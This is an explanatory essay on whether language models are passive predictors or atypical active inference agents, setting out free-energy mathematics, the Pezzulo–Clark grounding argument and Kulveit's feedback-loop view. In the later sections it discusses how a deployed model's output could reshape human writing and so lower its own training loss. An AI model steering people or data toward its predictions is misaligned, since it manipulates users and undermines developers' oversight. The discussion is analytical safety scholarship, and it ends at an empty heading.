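# Are language models passive predictors or atypical active inference agents?

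## Prediction, action and how language models are trained

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how living things perceive and act. According to the theory, an organism constantly predicts what its senses will register, and it keeps the gap between prediction and sensation small by revising its picture of the world or by changing the world to fit that picture. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, began publishing the underlying ideas about twenty years ago, and he and his collaborators have since extended them from the brain to living things in general. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text. Because prediction is central to both, researchers have asked whether the theory also describes language models.

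Some leading active inference theorists, including Friston, call the models that generative AI learns "passive" in *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024). An animal's model has to predict and control how the animal's actions will affect its senses, so the animal keeps testing the model by acting. They hold that genuine understanding depends on such tests. Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, disagrees. In *Predictive Minds*, a response to an early version of that paper, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models as atypical active inference agents. They argue that what a model writes does change the world, and that some of the changes can reach the text on which developers train later models. In their view, the models lack fast feedback on the effects of their output.

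### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, after "She put the kettle on the", a model might give "stove" a probability of 0.5, "hob" 0.25 and "table" 0.2, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens. If the training text continues with "hob", the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the text continued with "stove", the loss would be about 0.69. The loss would be 0 for a token given a probability of 1, and about 6.9 for one given 0.001.

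An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "hob" becomes slightly more probable after openings of this kind. Raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.40 would cut the loss on this sentence to 0.92. But the probabilities must add up to one, so the same adjustments raise the loss on sentences that continue some other way, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If half of all texts with this opening continued with "stove" and half with "hob", the best possible predictor would give each a probability of 0.5 and have an average loss of 0.69. Further training could not reduce that loss, because it comes from the variety in the text.

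Kulveit and colleagues trace the common picture of language models as mere predictors to this training objective. But the objective doesn't cover all of a model's training. Developers build a chatbot in stages, and pretraining is the first and usually the largest. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of web pages, books and code, and the procedure just described changes its weights throughout. The resulting model continues text well but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

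Post-training supplies that tendency by changing the weights further. Developers typically train the model on sample conversations, with the same next-token loss, and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer or attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring output more likely. The model is now training on text it generated itself, and the score does not measure how well the model predicted anything.

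During deployment, when people use the finished model, it still draws one token at a time from its probabilities, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Its weights ordinarily stay as post-training left them. A user's message affects the reply because it becomes part of the text the model predicts from. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations generally store notes and insert them into that text. To change the weights, developers have to train the model again. The new training data may include material that earlier models wrote or influenced, which is the slow training-data loop in Kulveit's argument.

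### An animal in the sun

Active inference starts from a different problem, staying alive. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a creature under the midday sun that has to keep its body temperature near 37 °C. Its brain has no direct access to that temperature and must infer it from the signals of temperature-sensitive nerve endings. According to the theory, the animal has a generative model, which consists of a probability for each state its body might be in and, for each state, the probability of each signal. "Belief" here means a set of probabilities that the nervous system embodies, and doesn't imply conscious thought.

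Here, *o* is the observation (the signal) and *s* is the hidden state that causes it (the body's condition). The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the word "surprisal" because the quantity measures how improbable a signal was, not a feeling of being startled. The loss on a token has the same formula, so in this technical sense pretraining reduces a language model's surprise at its training text.

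The animal expects a normal temperature but receives a signal that means "hot". It can remove part of the mismatch through perception, by concluding that it is overheating. It can also act, by walking into the shade so that the next signal is milder.

To evaluate surprise exactly, the animal would have to add up the probability of the signal under every hidden state that might have produced it. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, illustrates the difficulty with a small model of 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values. The sum would have 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. The theory therefore works with a substitute that an organism could compute, the variational free energy F:

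F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

The symbols have these meanings:

- q(s) is the animal's current belief, the probability it gives to each hidden state.
- E_q is an average over the hidden states, each weighted by q(s).
- p(o,s) is the generative model: the probability that state s and signal o occur together. It equals p(s), the prior probability of the state, multiplied by p(o|s), the probability of the signal in that state.
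- p(s|o) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes once the signal has arrived.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and can never be negative.
- p(o) is the overall probability of the signal under the model, so −ln p(o) is the surprise.

The second form follows from the first because p(o,s) equals p(s|o) × p(o). The term ln p(o) does not depend on s, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and the average of the remaining terms is the divergence by definition. Since the divergence is never negative, F is at least as large as surprise.

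Perception changes q(s), the belief about the body's present state, and can shrink the divergence, at best to zero. But the surprise, −ln p(o), does not depend on q(s). As Buckley and colleagues point out, better inference therefore gives the animal a closer estimate of its surprise without lowering it. As long as the generative model stays the same, the animal can lower its surprise only by acting to get a different signal.

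Invented numbers can illustrate the division. Suppose the model's prior probability is 0.9 for a normal temperature and 0.1 for overheating, and a "hot" signal has a probability of 0.8 when the animal is overheating and 0.1 when it is not. The overall probability of "hot" is then 0.17.

| Moment | Signal | Belief in overheating | Divergence | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal arrives, belief not yet revised | hot | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.77 | 2.09 |
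| After perception | hot | 0.47 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| In the shade, after perceiving again | mild | 0.02 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Buckley and colleagues ran a simulation that shows the same order of events. Their agent lives on a line along which the temperature falls with distance from a heat source. It starts at a temperature of 20, and its model assumes that the temperature will drift to 4 by itself, which does not happen in the actual environment. At first the researchers kept the agent still and gave it equal confidence in its senses and its model. Free energy fell as the agent adjusted its estimate, which settled between the temperature it sensed and the temperature it expected. When they let the agent move, it made its false expectation true by travelling to a place where the temperature was 4, and free energy fell further.

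### The boundary between an organism and its world

To describe an organism acting on its surroundings, the theory has to separate the two. It does this with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, which *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) offers as an answer to what counts as a system. The blanket sorts everything into four groups of states. For the animal in the sun, the internal states are the activity of its nervous system. The external states include the sun, the air and the animal's body temperature, which the brain also has to infer. The sensory states (nerve endings) and active states (muscles and sweat glands) lie between the internal and external states.

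In the action-perception loop, external states affect sensory states, sensory states affect internal states, internal states drive active states, and active states change external states. Internal and external states affect each other only through the blanket, so an observer who knew the blanket's exact state would learn nothing more about the external states by inspecting the internal ones. De Vries uses this loop to distinguish robots and other embodied agents from what he calls "offline" AI. Much of the argument about language models concerns the step from external states back to sensory states.

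De Vries also points out that the formalism describes how internal states change, but does not require us to interpret those states as beliefs about the outside world. We can therefore conclude little about whether a system has a mind from its Markov blanket alone.

### Expectations that do not give way

The table above held the generative model constant. If the animal could change the model, it would have another way to remove the mismatch. Suppose it came to give overheating a prior probability of 0.9. The "hot" signal would then have a probability of 0.73 and a surprise of only 0.31, and the animal would stay in the sun until it died. Changing the model in this way is learning, and pretraining does the same to a language model by adjusting its weights to make a fixed text less surprising.

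An organism cannot safely resolve every mismatch between its predictions and its senses by changing its predictions. Active inference therefore includes fixed priors, which are predictions that evidence does not revise and that function as goals. In *Neural representation in active inference*, Pezzulo and colleagues compare them to the set points of a control system, such as the temperature on a thermostat. An animal that predicted its own sunburn and dehydration would fare badly, but one that keeps predicting a body temperature of 37 °C, even when its nerves register a higher one, will keep looking for shade.

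Kulveit told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the name "fixed prior" is "super unfortunate" (Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), because in ordinary statistics evidence is supposed to revise a prior. He guesses that evolution fixed a few simple quantities and that people learn the rest. For example, someone who has often been cold outdoors comes to expect to be wearing a sweater at 10 °C, and this expectation leads them to pick one up on the way out. He adds that without fixed priors, an active inference system would by default try to make its environment more predictable, a tendency behind the objection known as the dark room problem. For choices that depend on the future, the theory also includes expected free energy, a quantity an organism can use to compare plans.

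The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh is a sympathetic reader, but he does not accept the translation of goals into beliefs. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of the textbook of the same title by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, he doubts that a bacterium believes anything about how likely its preferred states are, and he maintains that a prescription cannot be reduced to a description.

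### How well established the theory is

Far more neuroscientists accept the claim about perception than the claim about action. The claim about perception, usually called predictive processing, is that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) trace the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and write that his view of perception as inference "now dominates the neurosciences". They are the most prominent advocates of predictive processing, and some critics find the physiological evidence for it weak. Kulveit, however, also told Filan that predictive processing is fairly uncontroversial and that neuroscientists disagree about whether the same machinery governs action.

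*Prediction in action*, a review of experimental work on planning, decision-making, motor control and sensorimotor adaptation, found results broadly consistent with some of active inference's predictions. It called the support "fragmentary" because most of the studies were not designed to distinguish active inference from rival theories such as reinforcement learning and optimal control.

Another objection is mathematical. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that in the most popular formulation of active inference, perception and action in effect optimise two different free energies rather than a single quantity, and that this separation is a design choice that does not follow from the variational mathematics. The identity for F above still holds, but the objection weakens the argument that a system which reduces prediction error by learning should, for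 the same reason, be expected to reduce it by acting. Kulveit and colleagues rely on that argument when they predict that a language model with a tighter loop would learn to change the world to fit its predictions.

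## The case that language models are passive predictors

Language models and the brain, as active inference describes it, both predict by means of a generative model. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo and colleagues accept the similarity but argue that organisms acquire and use their models in a fundamentally different way. The five authors are Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome, the neuroscientists Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek and Karl Friston, and the philosopher Andy Clark. Their argument has five premises:

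1. Living organisms learn their generative models by acting on their surroundings and predicting how their actions will change what they sense.
2. These models have to keep a body alive, so what they predict matters to the organism.
3. Acting with something at stake anchors the models to the body and the world, and constantly puts them to the test.
4. Language models learn from text that other people wrote and selected. They do not act on the world while they learn, and they have no body to look after.
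5. Genuine understanding requires models that action has anchored to the world.

Therefore language models trained in this way lack something that genuine understanding requires, however well they write.

The authors add that purposeful interaction gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering" (article highlights, also in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction*, 2024). Everything an organism learns later, including from words, depends on that core.

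Most of the dispute concerns the fifth premise, which Pezzulo and colleagues state as an assumption in *Neural representation in active inference*. They write that if meaning and understanding are inherently connected to action, then generative AI that does not interact with its surroundings lacks the grounding that understanding needs. Grounding is the connection between a system's words or internal states and the things they are about. Someone who thinks a system can get this connection from text alone could accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion.

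### What acting adds to a model

The same paper describes how a pattern of brain activity might come to mean something. In the parts of the brain that support navigation, some patterns exist before the animal has explored anything. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, these patterns are at first templates without meaning. As the animal moves around, particular patterns become linked to particular places and so come to stand for them.

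A simulation of a rodent's whiskers illustrates how much an animal could learn from acting alone. The simulated animal sweeps its whiskers back and forth and predicts a touch at the end of each forward sweep. It widens the next sweep if the predicted touch doesn't come, and narrows it if a touch comes when it did not predict one. After a few cycles, the width of the sweep matches the distance to the object in front of the animal. The generative model has variables only for whisker movements and the sensations that follow them, not for objects or distance. Yet an observer could work out the distance from the width of the sweep. Pezzulo and colleagues caution that this would not show that the animal represents distance in the usual sense. They would look for evidence that its brain uses the information, for instance to make decisions.

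In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) argues that acting also teaches an animal to tell causes from correlations. He often sees his cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other to appear. If he treads on the cat's tail, he causes the wail and scratch that follow.

Suppose someone is home half the time and usually has both a lamp and a radio on while there. A learner that only watches finds the radio on 90% of the time when the lamp is on and 10% when it is off. It would find the same percentages if the lamp's switch also operated the radio, somewhat unreliably. More watching cannot show whether the person's presence or the switch explains the pattern, but a learner that flips the switch itself at random moments can find out. If the person's presence explains it, the radio will be on half the time whether the lamp is on or off, but if the switch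 operates the radio, the 90% and 10% will remain.

Clark allows that text-trained models can learn something about causes. People write about what they did and what happened next, so a language model can learn from text that lamps do not operate radios. He calls such descriptions a "verbal fossil trail" of human action and says they give the models a real window onto the world. But in his view the models have no way to test what they have picked up. He compares them to someone who has a library of every past experiment but cannot carry out a new one.

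### Three meanings of "passive"

The word "passive" covers at least three features of language models in this argument, and each has a different job to do.

| Sense of "passive" | In a language model | What the authors use it to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Others choose the data | Developers collect and filter the training text | Why the model cannot look for what it doesn't know, or find out what nobody has written down |
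| Outputs have no consequences for the learner | The training text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts | Why the model's knowledge of causes is second-hand and it cannot test that knowledge |
| No needs are at stake | The model has no body that its predictions help to keep alive | Why nothing matters to the model, and why its goals come from other people |

The papers explicitly define only the first sense of "passive". *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) calls training passive when other people select and curate the data and the learner does not gather it. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) similarly objects that generative models cannot choose what to attend to, read or ignore. Animals, by contrast, seek out experiences from which they expect to learn. An observation's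 expected information gain is the amount by which it would reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. In the example of the lamp and the radio, a learner that finds the two explanations equally likely gains nothing from more watching. If it switches the lamp on and checks the radio once, it can expect to gain about 0.15 bits, where one bit would be enough to tell it which explanation is right.

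The sentence about the kettle from the previous section illustrates the second sense. If a model in pretraining gives "stove" the highest probability but the author wrote "hob", the model predicts the next word from the text with "hob" in it. The model's error changes its weights but has no effect on the text that follows. By contrast, an animal that predicts a touch and moves its whisker partly determines what it will feel.

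A system can have some of the three features without the others. An algorithm that selects which examples a person should label for it chooses its own data, but it does not change the world those examples describe. Clark mentions the algorithms that place online advertisements and adjust their behaviour to buyers' responses. These algorithms get feedback on their outputs, but they have no needs. He thinks that more powerful AI that learned from the effects of its outputs in this way would come closer to the grip that humans have on the world, but would still lack bodily needs. A child in a classroom has plenty of needs, but a teacher chooses the material. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that such a child is not passive, because it learns among other people and with its own goals.

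An objection to one part of the argument may therefore not affect the others. If a language model began to choose its own data and learn from the effects of its output, that would undermine the part of the fourth premise about action but would not give the model the needs described in the second.

### The argument from bodily needs

An animal that looked for water only once it was dangerously dehydrated might not find any in time. Animals therefore regulate their bodies by anticipating their needs, which biologists call allostasis. Clark points out that humans feel thirst and hunger early enough to prevent a shortage. He writes that such predictions matter in a special way because the person's survival depends on them.

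In *Grounded world models*, Pezzulo and colleagues describe how the brain infers states such as dehydration or an energy deficit from interoception, the signals that come from inside the body, just as the animal in the sun infers its temperature. The brain then corrects these states in ways that range from sweating to buying an umbrella. They suggest that emotions may be inferred bodily states too.

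According to the paper, this system also gives an animal its sense of good and bad. An outcome is good if it brings the body closer to what it needs, so nobody outside the animal has to score it. Pezzulo and colleagues cite a finding that the insula, a brain region that monitors the state of the body, responds to the same visual cues of food when the animal is hungry and has a use for them, but not at other times.

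Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, apply the contrast to AI training. Researchers select the data, define the tasks, monitor success and alter the architecture, even in pretraining, which developers call "self-supervised" because the text supplies the right answers. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually shape the rewards as well. Unlike hunger, which reflects what an animal needs, these rewards reflect what developers want from a model. Pezzulo and Levin list active learning and self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, among the artificial counterparts of biological autonomy. They object that neither is tied to keeping the system in existence.

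Active inference theorists differ on whether a machine would need a living body to have something at stake. *The Problem of Meaning*, a paper on artificial agency, starts from the premise that the information in a computer means something to its users but nothing to the computer. It proposes that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own, the imperative to minimise expected free energy, and so perceive its environment as meaningful. The paper also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy, much as a model of intelligence need not be intelligent, and that real autonomy may require a material body. Clark sees nothing in AI systems' current situation that would push them to develop a survival instinct, but he does not rule one out.

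### How brains recognise their own effects

Unlike a spectator, a creature that acts causes some of what it senses, and it has to distinguish those sensations from the rest. When a person speaks, they hear their own voice along with every other sound in the room. If their brain could not tell the two apart, they would misjudge what was happening around them.

Animals solve this with a signal called corollary discharge. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a signal derived from that command to its sensory areas. From this signal the brain predicts what the movement will feel, look or sound like, and compares the prediction with the sensation that arrives:

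remaining error = actual sensation − sensation predicted from the command

If a sensation matches the brain's prediction, little error remains, so the brain dampens its response and treats the sensation as one it caused. The brain issues no command for a sound someone else makes, so nothing cancels the sound and the brain processes it in full.

In *A History of Corollary Discharge*, Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) write that the concept dates to 1950 and that much of the later work relied on African weakly electric fish. These fish emit brief electric pulses to communicate and sense their surroundings. Part of their brain produces a "negative image" of the input it predicts, which cancels the effect of the fish's own pulses. Whitford and Ford (2026) report in *A primer on corollary discharges* that researchers have traced the signal in crickets to a single nerve cell, which suppresses the insect's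 hearing while it chirps.

Researchers usually have to infer the signal indirectly in humans. In the most common experiment, volunteers repeat a syllable such as "ah" while sensors record their brain activity, then listen to a recording of themselves. The auditory cortex responds less while they are speaking than while they are listening, although the sound is the same. If the experimenters distort the voice as the volunteers speak, the response increases. The brain must therefore be predicting what the voice will sound like, not just turning down its hearing during speech. Whitford and Ford report that more than a dozen studies have found this suppression to be weaker in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it, and suggest that this may be why some patients attribute sensations they produced themselves, including inner speech, to someone else.

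In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo and colleagues call the ability to separate one's own effects from external events a foundational step towards a deep understanding of the world. *Grounded world models* adds that the mechanism behind this ability, corollary discharge, may also contribute to the sense of being in control of an action. Corollary discharge can hardly be sufficient for understanding, since nematode worms have it too, and neither claim implies that it is. A language model has no use for such a signal during pretraining, because no part of the text depends on what the model has just predicted.

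### Whether language comes first or last

By July 2026 the argument had moved from chatbots to robots. *Grounded world models* opens with the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To carry it out, a robot has to know where the cup is, whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it without breaking it and why the speaker would mind if it broke. Pezzulo and colleagues call this knowledge a world model. It consists of hidden states of the environment and a rule for how they change when the agent acts. The rule gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′, given the present state s and the action a.

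Many robot developers start with a language model pretrained on text, then train it further on images and robot movements, so that everything else builds on what it learned from language. The authors maintain that humans develop the other way round. Children handle objects before they can name them, so the word "fragile" attaches to experience they already have. They also exchange looks and gestures and take turns with other people before they talk, and conversation builds on these skills. In their view, a robot that starts from text has to work out how to connect words to things, a connection that children have from the beginning.

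Their evidence comes largely from brain circuits that seem to have acquired a second use. The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex track where an animal is. Place cells in the hippocampus typically fire at one location, and grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at many locations in a hexagonal lattice. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a tone whose pitch kept changing, and released the lever when the tone reached a target pitch. Some of the cells that fire at particular locations during navigation also fired at particular pitches.

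Humans appear to reuse the system for more abstract purposes. In another study, volunteers learned how competent and how popular a set of fictional characters were, then drew conclusions about them. If competence is one axis and popularity the other, comparing two characters resembles moving across a map. Activity in the entorhinal cortex rose and fell once for every 60 degrees that the direction of this imagined movement turned, as a hexagonal lattice would predict.

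These results support the claim that human thought reuses circuits for moving about in the world, but they are weaker evidence that thought has to be built this way. The authors accept that active and passive learning may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. They also give a practical reason why AI took the opposite route. Text is abundant, compact and easy to process on existing hardware, while sensory experience is continuous and requires more resources.

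### Pretraining followed by interaction

*Shared worlds, shared minds* describes three ways to build future robots. Developers could keep training them on ever larger human-made datasets, let them learn by acting on their surroundings, or let them learn by acting in the company of people. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston grant that for many purposes it may not matter which route produced a working robot. They also consider the possibility that, with enough varied data, a system would encounter every relevant situation and not need agency.

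But they suspect that a system that learns only from what people know and express, and cannot experiment, would be unable to go beyond it. Animals, by contrast, are active on every timescale. They move their eyes to see, pursue goals over hours or years, and as groups alter the environment in which their young will learn. The authors' example of an interactive AI system is a digital sports coach with no body. It gives athletes advice, predicts how they will perform and learns from the results which advice helps. Such a coach would meet the requirement that outputs have consequences, but not the requirement that the system have needs.

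People have fewer opportunities to oversee a system that teaches itself by experiment, and may not understand what it has learned. This is one reason the authors are drawn to learning with people. They compare it to football, where a player learns to pass only because others are ready to receive the ball. Systems that learned this way might come to share human assumptions about objects and about how to behave. For now, the authors warn, a chatbot's fluency can make people believe it shares those assumptions when it doesn't.

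The ceiling would apply to systems that learn from human data alone, but developers no longer train their models only on such data. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that self-play and reinforcement learning from human feedback are already making AI systems more interactive. *Grounded world models* also concedes that an interactive stage, in which the system engages with its environment or with people, can follow passive pretraining, but notes that this stage is typically much shorter.

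Their remaining objection is mainly about order. In animals, action guides learning from the beginning and everything else builds on it, whereas AI systems start to act only after pretraining has formed the model. Pezzulo and Levin believe that developers cannot easily add autonomy at the end. In *Grounded world models*, Pezzulo and colleagues are less sure. They leave open whether the capacities needed to cooperate smoothly with people can come late in development, and write that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They also consider it unclear whether mostly passive training will ever run into fundamental limits.

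That position is more cautious than the one in *Generating meaning*, which called testing a model through action "essential" to genuine understanding. Only Pezzulo and Cisek co-wrote both papers, so the later wording does not commit Clark, Parr or Friston. It is closer to Kulveit's view in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that passivity is a matter of degree.

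## The case that language models are atypical active inference agents

Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) set out this view in April 2023 in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Kulveit and his co-authors developed the argument that November in *Predictive Minds*. Kulveit told Filan that one of his motives was to respond to the increasingly popular idea in AI safety that language models are simulators.

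### The simulator view

According to the simulator view, a model learns in pretraining the patterns by which texts unfold, and can then continue almost any text. Kulveit associates the idea with a pseudonymous writer called Janus. Its proponents compare a model to the laws of physics, which govern a rock, a cat and a chess player but do not have the player's goal of winning. Similarly, a model can write both sides of an argument between a general and a pacifist without sharing the aims of either. Proponents call each character a simulacrum, and it lasts only as long as the text continues to portray it.

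The view that language models are simulators is reassuring in one respect, because during pretraining a model assigns probabilities to text that already exists, so training cannot reward it for the effects of its words. Kulveit worried that some people had begun to base safety ideas on this view. Those ideas may fail if models do not remain simulators.

Kulveit and colleagues also discuss two less generous accounts of language models. In one, they are "stochastic parrots" that string words together without a model of the world or of the reader. In the other, they have mastered the forms of language but not the reasoning and world knowledge that human thought also draws on. The simulator view is closer to active inference, because its proponents hold that a model can predict text well only by learning about the processes that produce it, and so indirectly about the world.

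### Two vocabularies for one process

Kulveit and Hadshar find it hard to name any deep difference between a simulator and a generative model. Much of their post consists of translation:

| Simulator view | Active inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Generative model | The trained network |
| Simulacrum | Generative model of a particular person or thing | The general in a story, or the assistant in a chat |
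| Next token of the training text | Sensory input | "hob", after "She put the kettle on the" |
| Loss on that token | Prediction error | 1.39, if the model gave "hob" a probability of 0.25 |
| No equivalent | Active states | Whatever a deployed model writes |

The post likens training to perception, since text comes in and the model changes to predict it better. Strictly, training is closer to learning, because it revises the generative model itself. But the post cites active inference researchers who regard learning as slow inference, so it can treat learning and perception as one process at different speeds. A deployed model also does something closer to perception in the narrow sense when it infers from the opening lines of a document whether a recipe or a contract will follow.

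If the translation is right, active inference implies that a large enough language model should develop a rich model of the world. According to the theory, reducing prediction error is enough for a system of sufficient capacity to develop such a model of its world, and language reflects the world. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite a study of a network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Pezzulo and Clark could accept this result, because their objection is that models cannot test what they have learned. The dispute is therefore about the last row of the table.

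### Four ways for output to change the world

In terms of the Markov blanket, the boundary between a system and its surroundings, Kulveit and colleagues count a language model's output as active states and its training text as sensory states. They list four pathways by which the output can affect the world, and each of them can leave traces in text:

1. People publish what a model writes on web pages.
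2. Users ask a model for a plan and carry it out. If someone opens a café on a chatbot's advice, for example, the customers may review it online.
3. Other software takes a model's text as its input. A program might send a customer's complaint to whichever department the model named.
4. Models influence how people think. A student who learned a concept from a chatbot may later explain it to others in the chatbot's terms.

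The paper calls each token in a conversation a "micro-action" and argues that together these actions change the world and some of what people write about it. It concludes that models have at least one way "to bring the world of words closer to their predictions".

A little mathematics shows what that would involve. Let r be the distribution of human writing, s the distribution that the model assigns to it, and H(r) the entropy of human writing, a measure of its variety. The average loss is then:

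average loss = KL(r || s) + H(r)

*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses this identity to explain pretraining and describes the entropy as a constant that the model cannot affect. That is correct as long as r stays the same, but a deployed model can change r through any of Kulveit's four pathways.

Suppose that half of all writers say the kettle is on the "stove" and half say the "hob", while a model gives "stove" a probability of 0.8 and "hob" 0.2. Its average loss is 0.92. Training can bring the model's probabilities to 0.5 each and the loss down to 0.69, the lowest value possible for that text. But if the model stays as it is and its output leads people to write "stove" 80% of the time, the loss falls to 0.50, which is below that minimum. This shows that such a change in the text would reduce the loss, but not that training would favour a model that causes it.

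Language models have no muscles, but they are embodied in the sense that they interact physically with some part of the universe. Kulveit and colleagues borrow the distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated in this way from the researcher Simon McGregor. The active inference formalism seems to require only that an agent be physically situated. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes an agent's body as an interface of sensors and actuators that connects it to an environment, whatever the interface is made of.

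Kulveit offered Filan a thought experiment to show how sensing can gradually become acting. At first, your muscles cannot contract. Other people move your hand, and the muscles only report its position, like any other sense organ. Then the muscles gain a slight ability to contract. When the brain predicts a contraction of 0.75 and a muscle registers 0.6, the muscle tightens a little to reduce the difference. The muscle has started to act, although the brain can go on making predictions much as before. Kulveit thinks the difference between perception and action lies mainly at the boundary of the system. A language model fits this description fairly well. It computes probabilities for the next token in both pretraining and deployment, but in deployment software draws a token from them and sends it out into the world.

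Still, affecting the world is not enough to make something an agent. A printed railway timetable is not an agent, even though it determines when thousands of people arrive at a station. The four pathways also do not by themselves answer Pezzulo and colleagues' objection that a model's outputs have no consequences for the model. To answer it, the outputs' effects on the world would have to affect the model in turn.

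### The missing return path

Kulveit and colleagues concede that language models mostly do not perceive the effects of their actions, and they regard this as the main difference between language models and ordinary active inference systems. A living organism acts and perceives continuously, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a language model only about once a year, and its training data included little of what the previous generation had caused.

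An animal senses the results of its own movements, but a language model's output comes from one set of weights, and any effect that output has on the training data reaches a different set. Kulveit and colleagues therefore add the condition that successive models must be similar enough, and have enough capacity, to "self-identify" with one another. Leventov, one of the co-authors, had already proposed treating a whole line of models as a single agent. In *How evolutionary lineages of LLMs can plan their own future*, he recalls that he first counted the developers' beliefs among the internal states of such a lineage, so that the team and its technology formed one agent. He later found it useful to separate the two for language models because, he argued, these lineages can plan their own future.

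Kulveit and Hadshar think the break between generations is less unusual than it looks. Any feedback loop is a chain in which one state of a system affects the world and the world affects a later state. People call the loop closed when successive states are nearly identical and the steps proceed at a similar pace. Animals meet both conditions, but in a line of language models the steps are long and the states may differ considerably.

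The authors foresee three routes by which the effects of deployment could reach later training:

1. Model output appears on the internet, and developers do not filter it out of the text on which they train the next generation.
2. Developers collect users' conversations with a chatbot and fine-tune later versions of the same model on them.
3. The model learns continuously online, with its outputs and users' responses serving directly as a training signal.

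Kulveit and colleagues rank these from the loosest loop to the tightest. A loop is tighter if it takes less time, if each version of the model keeps more of its predecessor's weights, and if interactions with the model make up a larger share of the training data. The loop through published output is typically loose, because months or years pass before the output returns, the next model may start from fresh weights, and its predecessor's words are a small part of the training data. With continuous learning, a model might adjust to a user's reply within minutes, keep nearly all its weights and train almost entirely on its own conversations.

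The three measures can change independently. If most new web pages came from one company's models, for example, published output would make up a large share of the data but would take just as long to return to the models. A ranking of real systems would therefore depend on the weight given to each measure, and the paper gives no formula for this.

Models also encounter their own output within a conversation, through web search and during reinforcement learning. The April post listed internet access among the ways to close the loop. The November paper counts internet access, learning within a conversation and reinforcement learning as only a minimal version of the loop, because what happens in deployment still doesn't reach later training. Kulveit told Filan that this matters because most of a model's deep understanding comes from pretraining, where it has no loop, and he guesses that a model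 that begins without one will find it hard to get causality right later. Pezzulo and Levin have much the same worry about adding autonomy at the end.

Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to tighten the loop deliberately, because customers want models that adapt quickly to new information and act independently. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the return path runs through the outside world, so whether the loop is closed is not an intrinsic property of an AI system. Two identical models could therefore differ in this respect if one company trained on its users' conversations and another deleted them.

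### Hallucination and the source of a sentence

The same comparison suggests an explanation for hallucination, language models' tendency to present false information as fact. Active inference theorists have described human perception as "constrained hallucination" because prediction errors keep the brain's predictions close to reality. People also sense the world from one place at one time.

Training text does not come from one fixed point of view. Kulveit and colleagues ask readers to imagine that they sense nothing except overheard conversations, and that every few minutes the speakers, the setting and the year change at random. If someone describes a woman who draws her sword and cries that heretics must die, a listener trying to predict the next sentence would have to consider that the description might come from a realistic account of the Middle Ages, a fantasy tale or a person playing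 a video game. A brain with only this kind of input would find imaginary worlds as real as current affairs. They conclude that we should expect some hallucinations from a system that predicts text with so little context.

They also point out that a deployed model predicts from its own earlier sentences as well as the user's. Suppose a user asks who runs a small museum, and the model gives each of two names a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random. That choice is no evidence about the museum, although the same name would have been good evidence if the user had supplied it. If the model treats its own choice like information from the user, it will go on to describe the director's career as though the name were known to be correct.

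Corollary discharge, the signal by which a brain predicts the effects of its own commands, protects people from most mistakes of this kind. It can fail, as in delusions of control, a psychiatric symptom in which patients feel that someone else is moving their hands. Kulveit and colleagues compare a deployed language model to a person in this condition. Kulveit told Filan that the parallel was "some very weak evidence" that brains and language models need not be fundamentally different.

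The paper suggests two remedies but tests neither. The first is to present training documents in a more systematic order, so that the model has a stable context. The second is to distinguish the model's own completions from the user's input. Chat systems insert markers between the user's words and the model's, but a marker identifies only who wrote a sentence. The model would still have to learn that its own guesses are not new evidence about the museum.

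### Why pure prediction might not last

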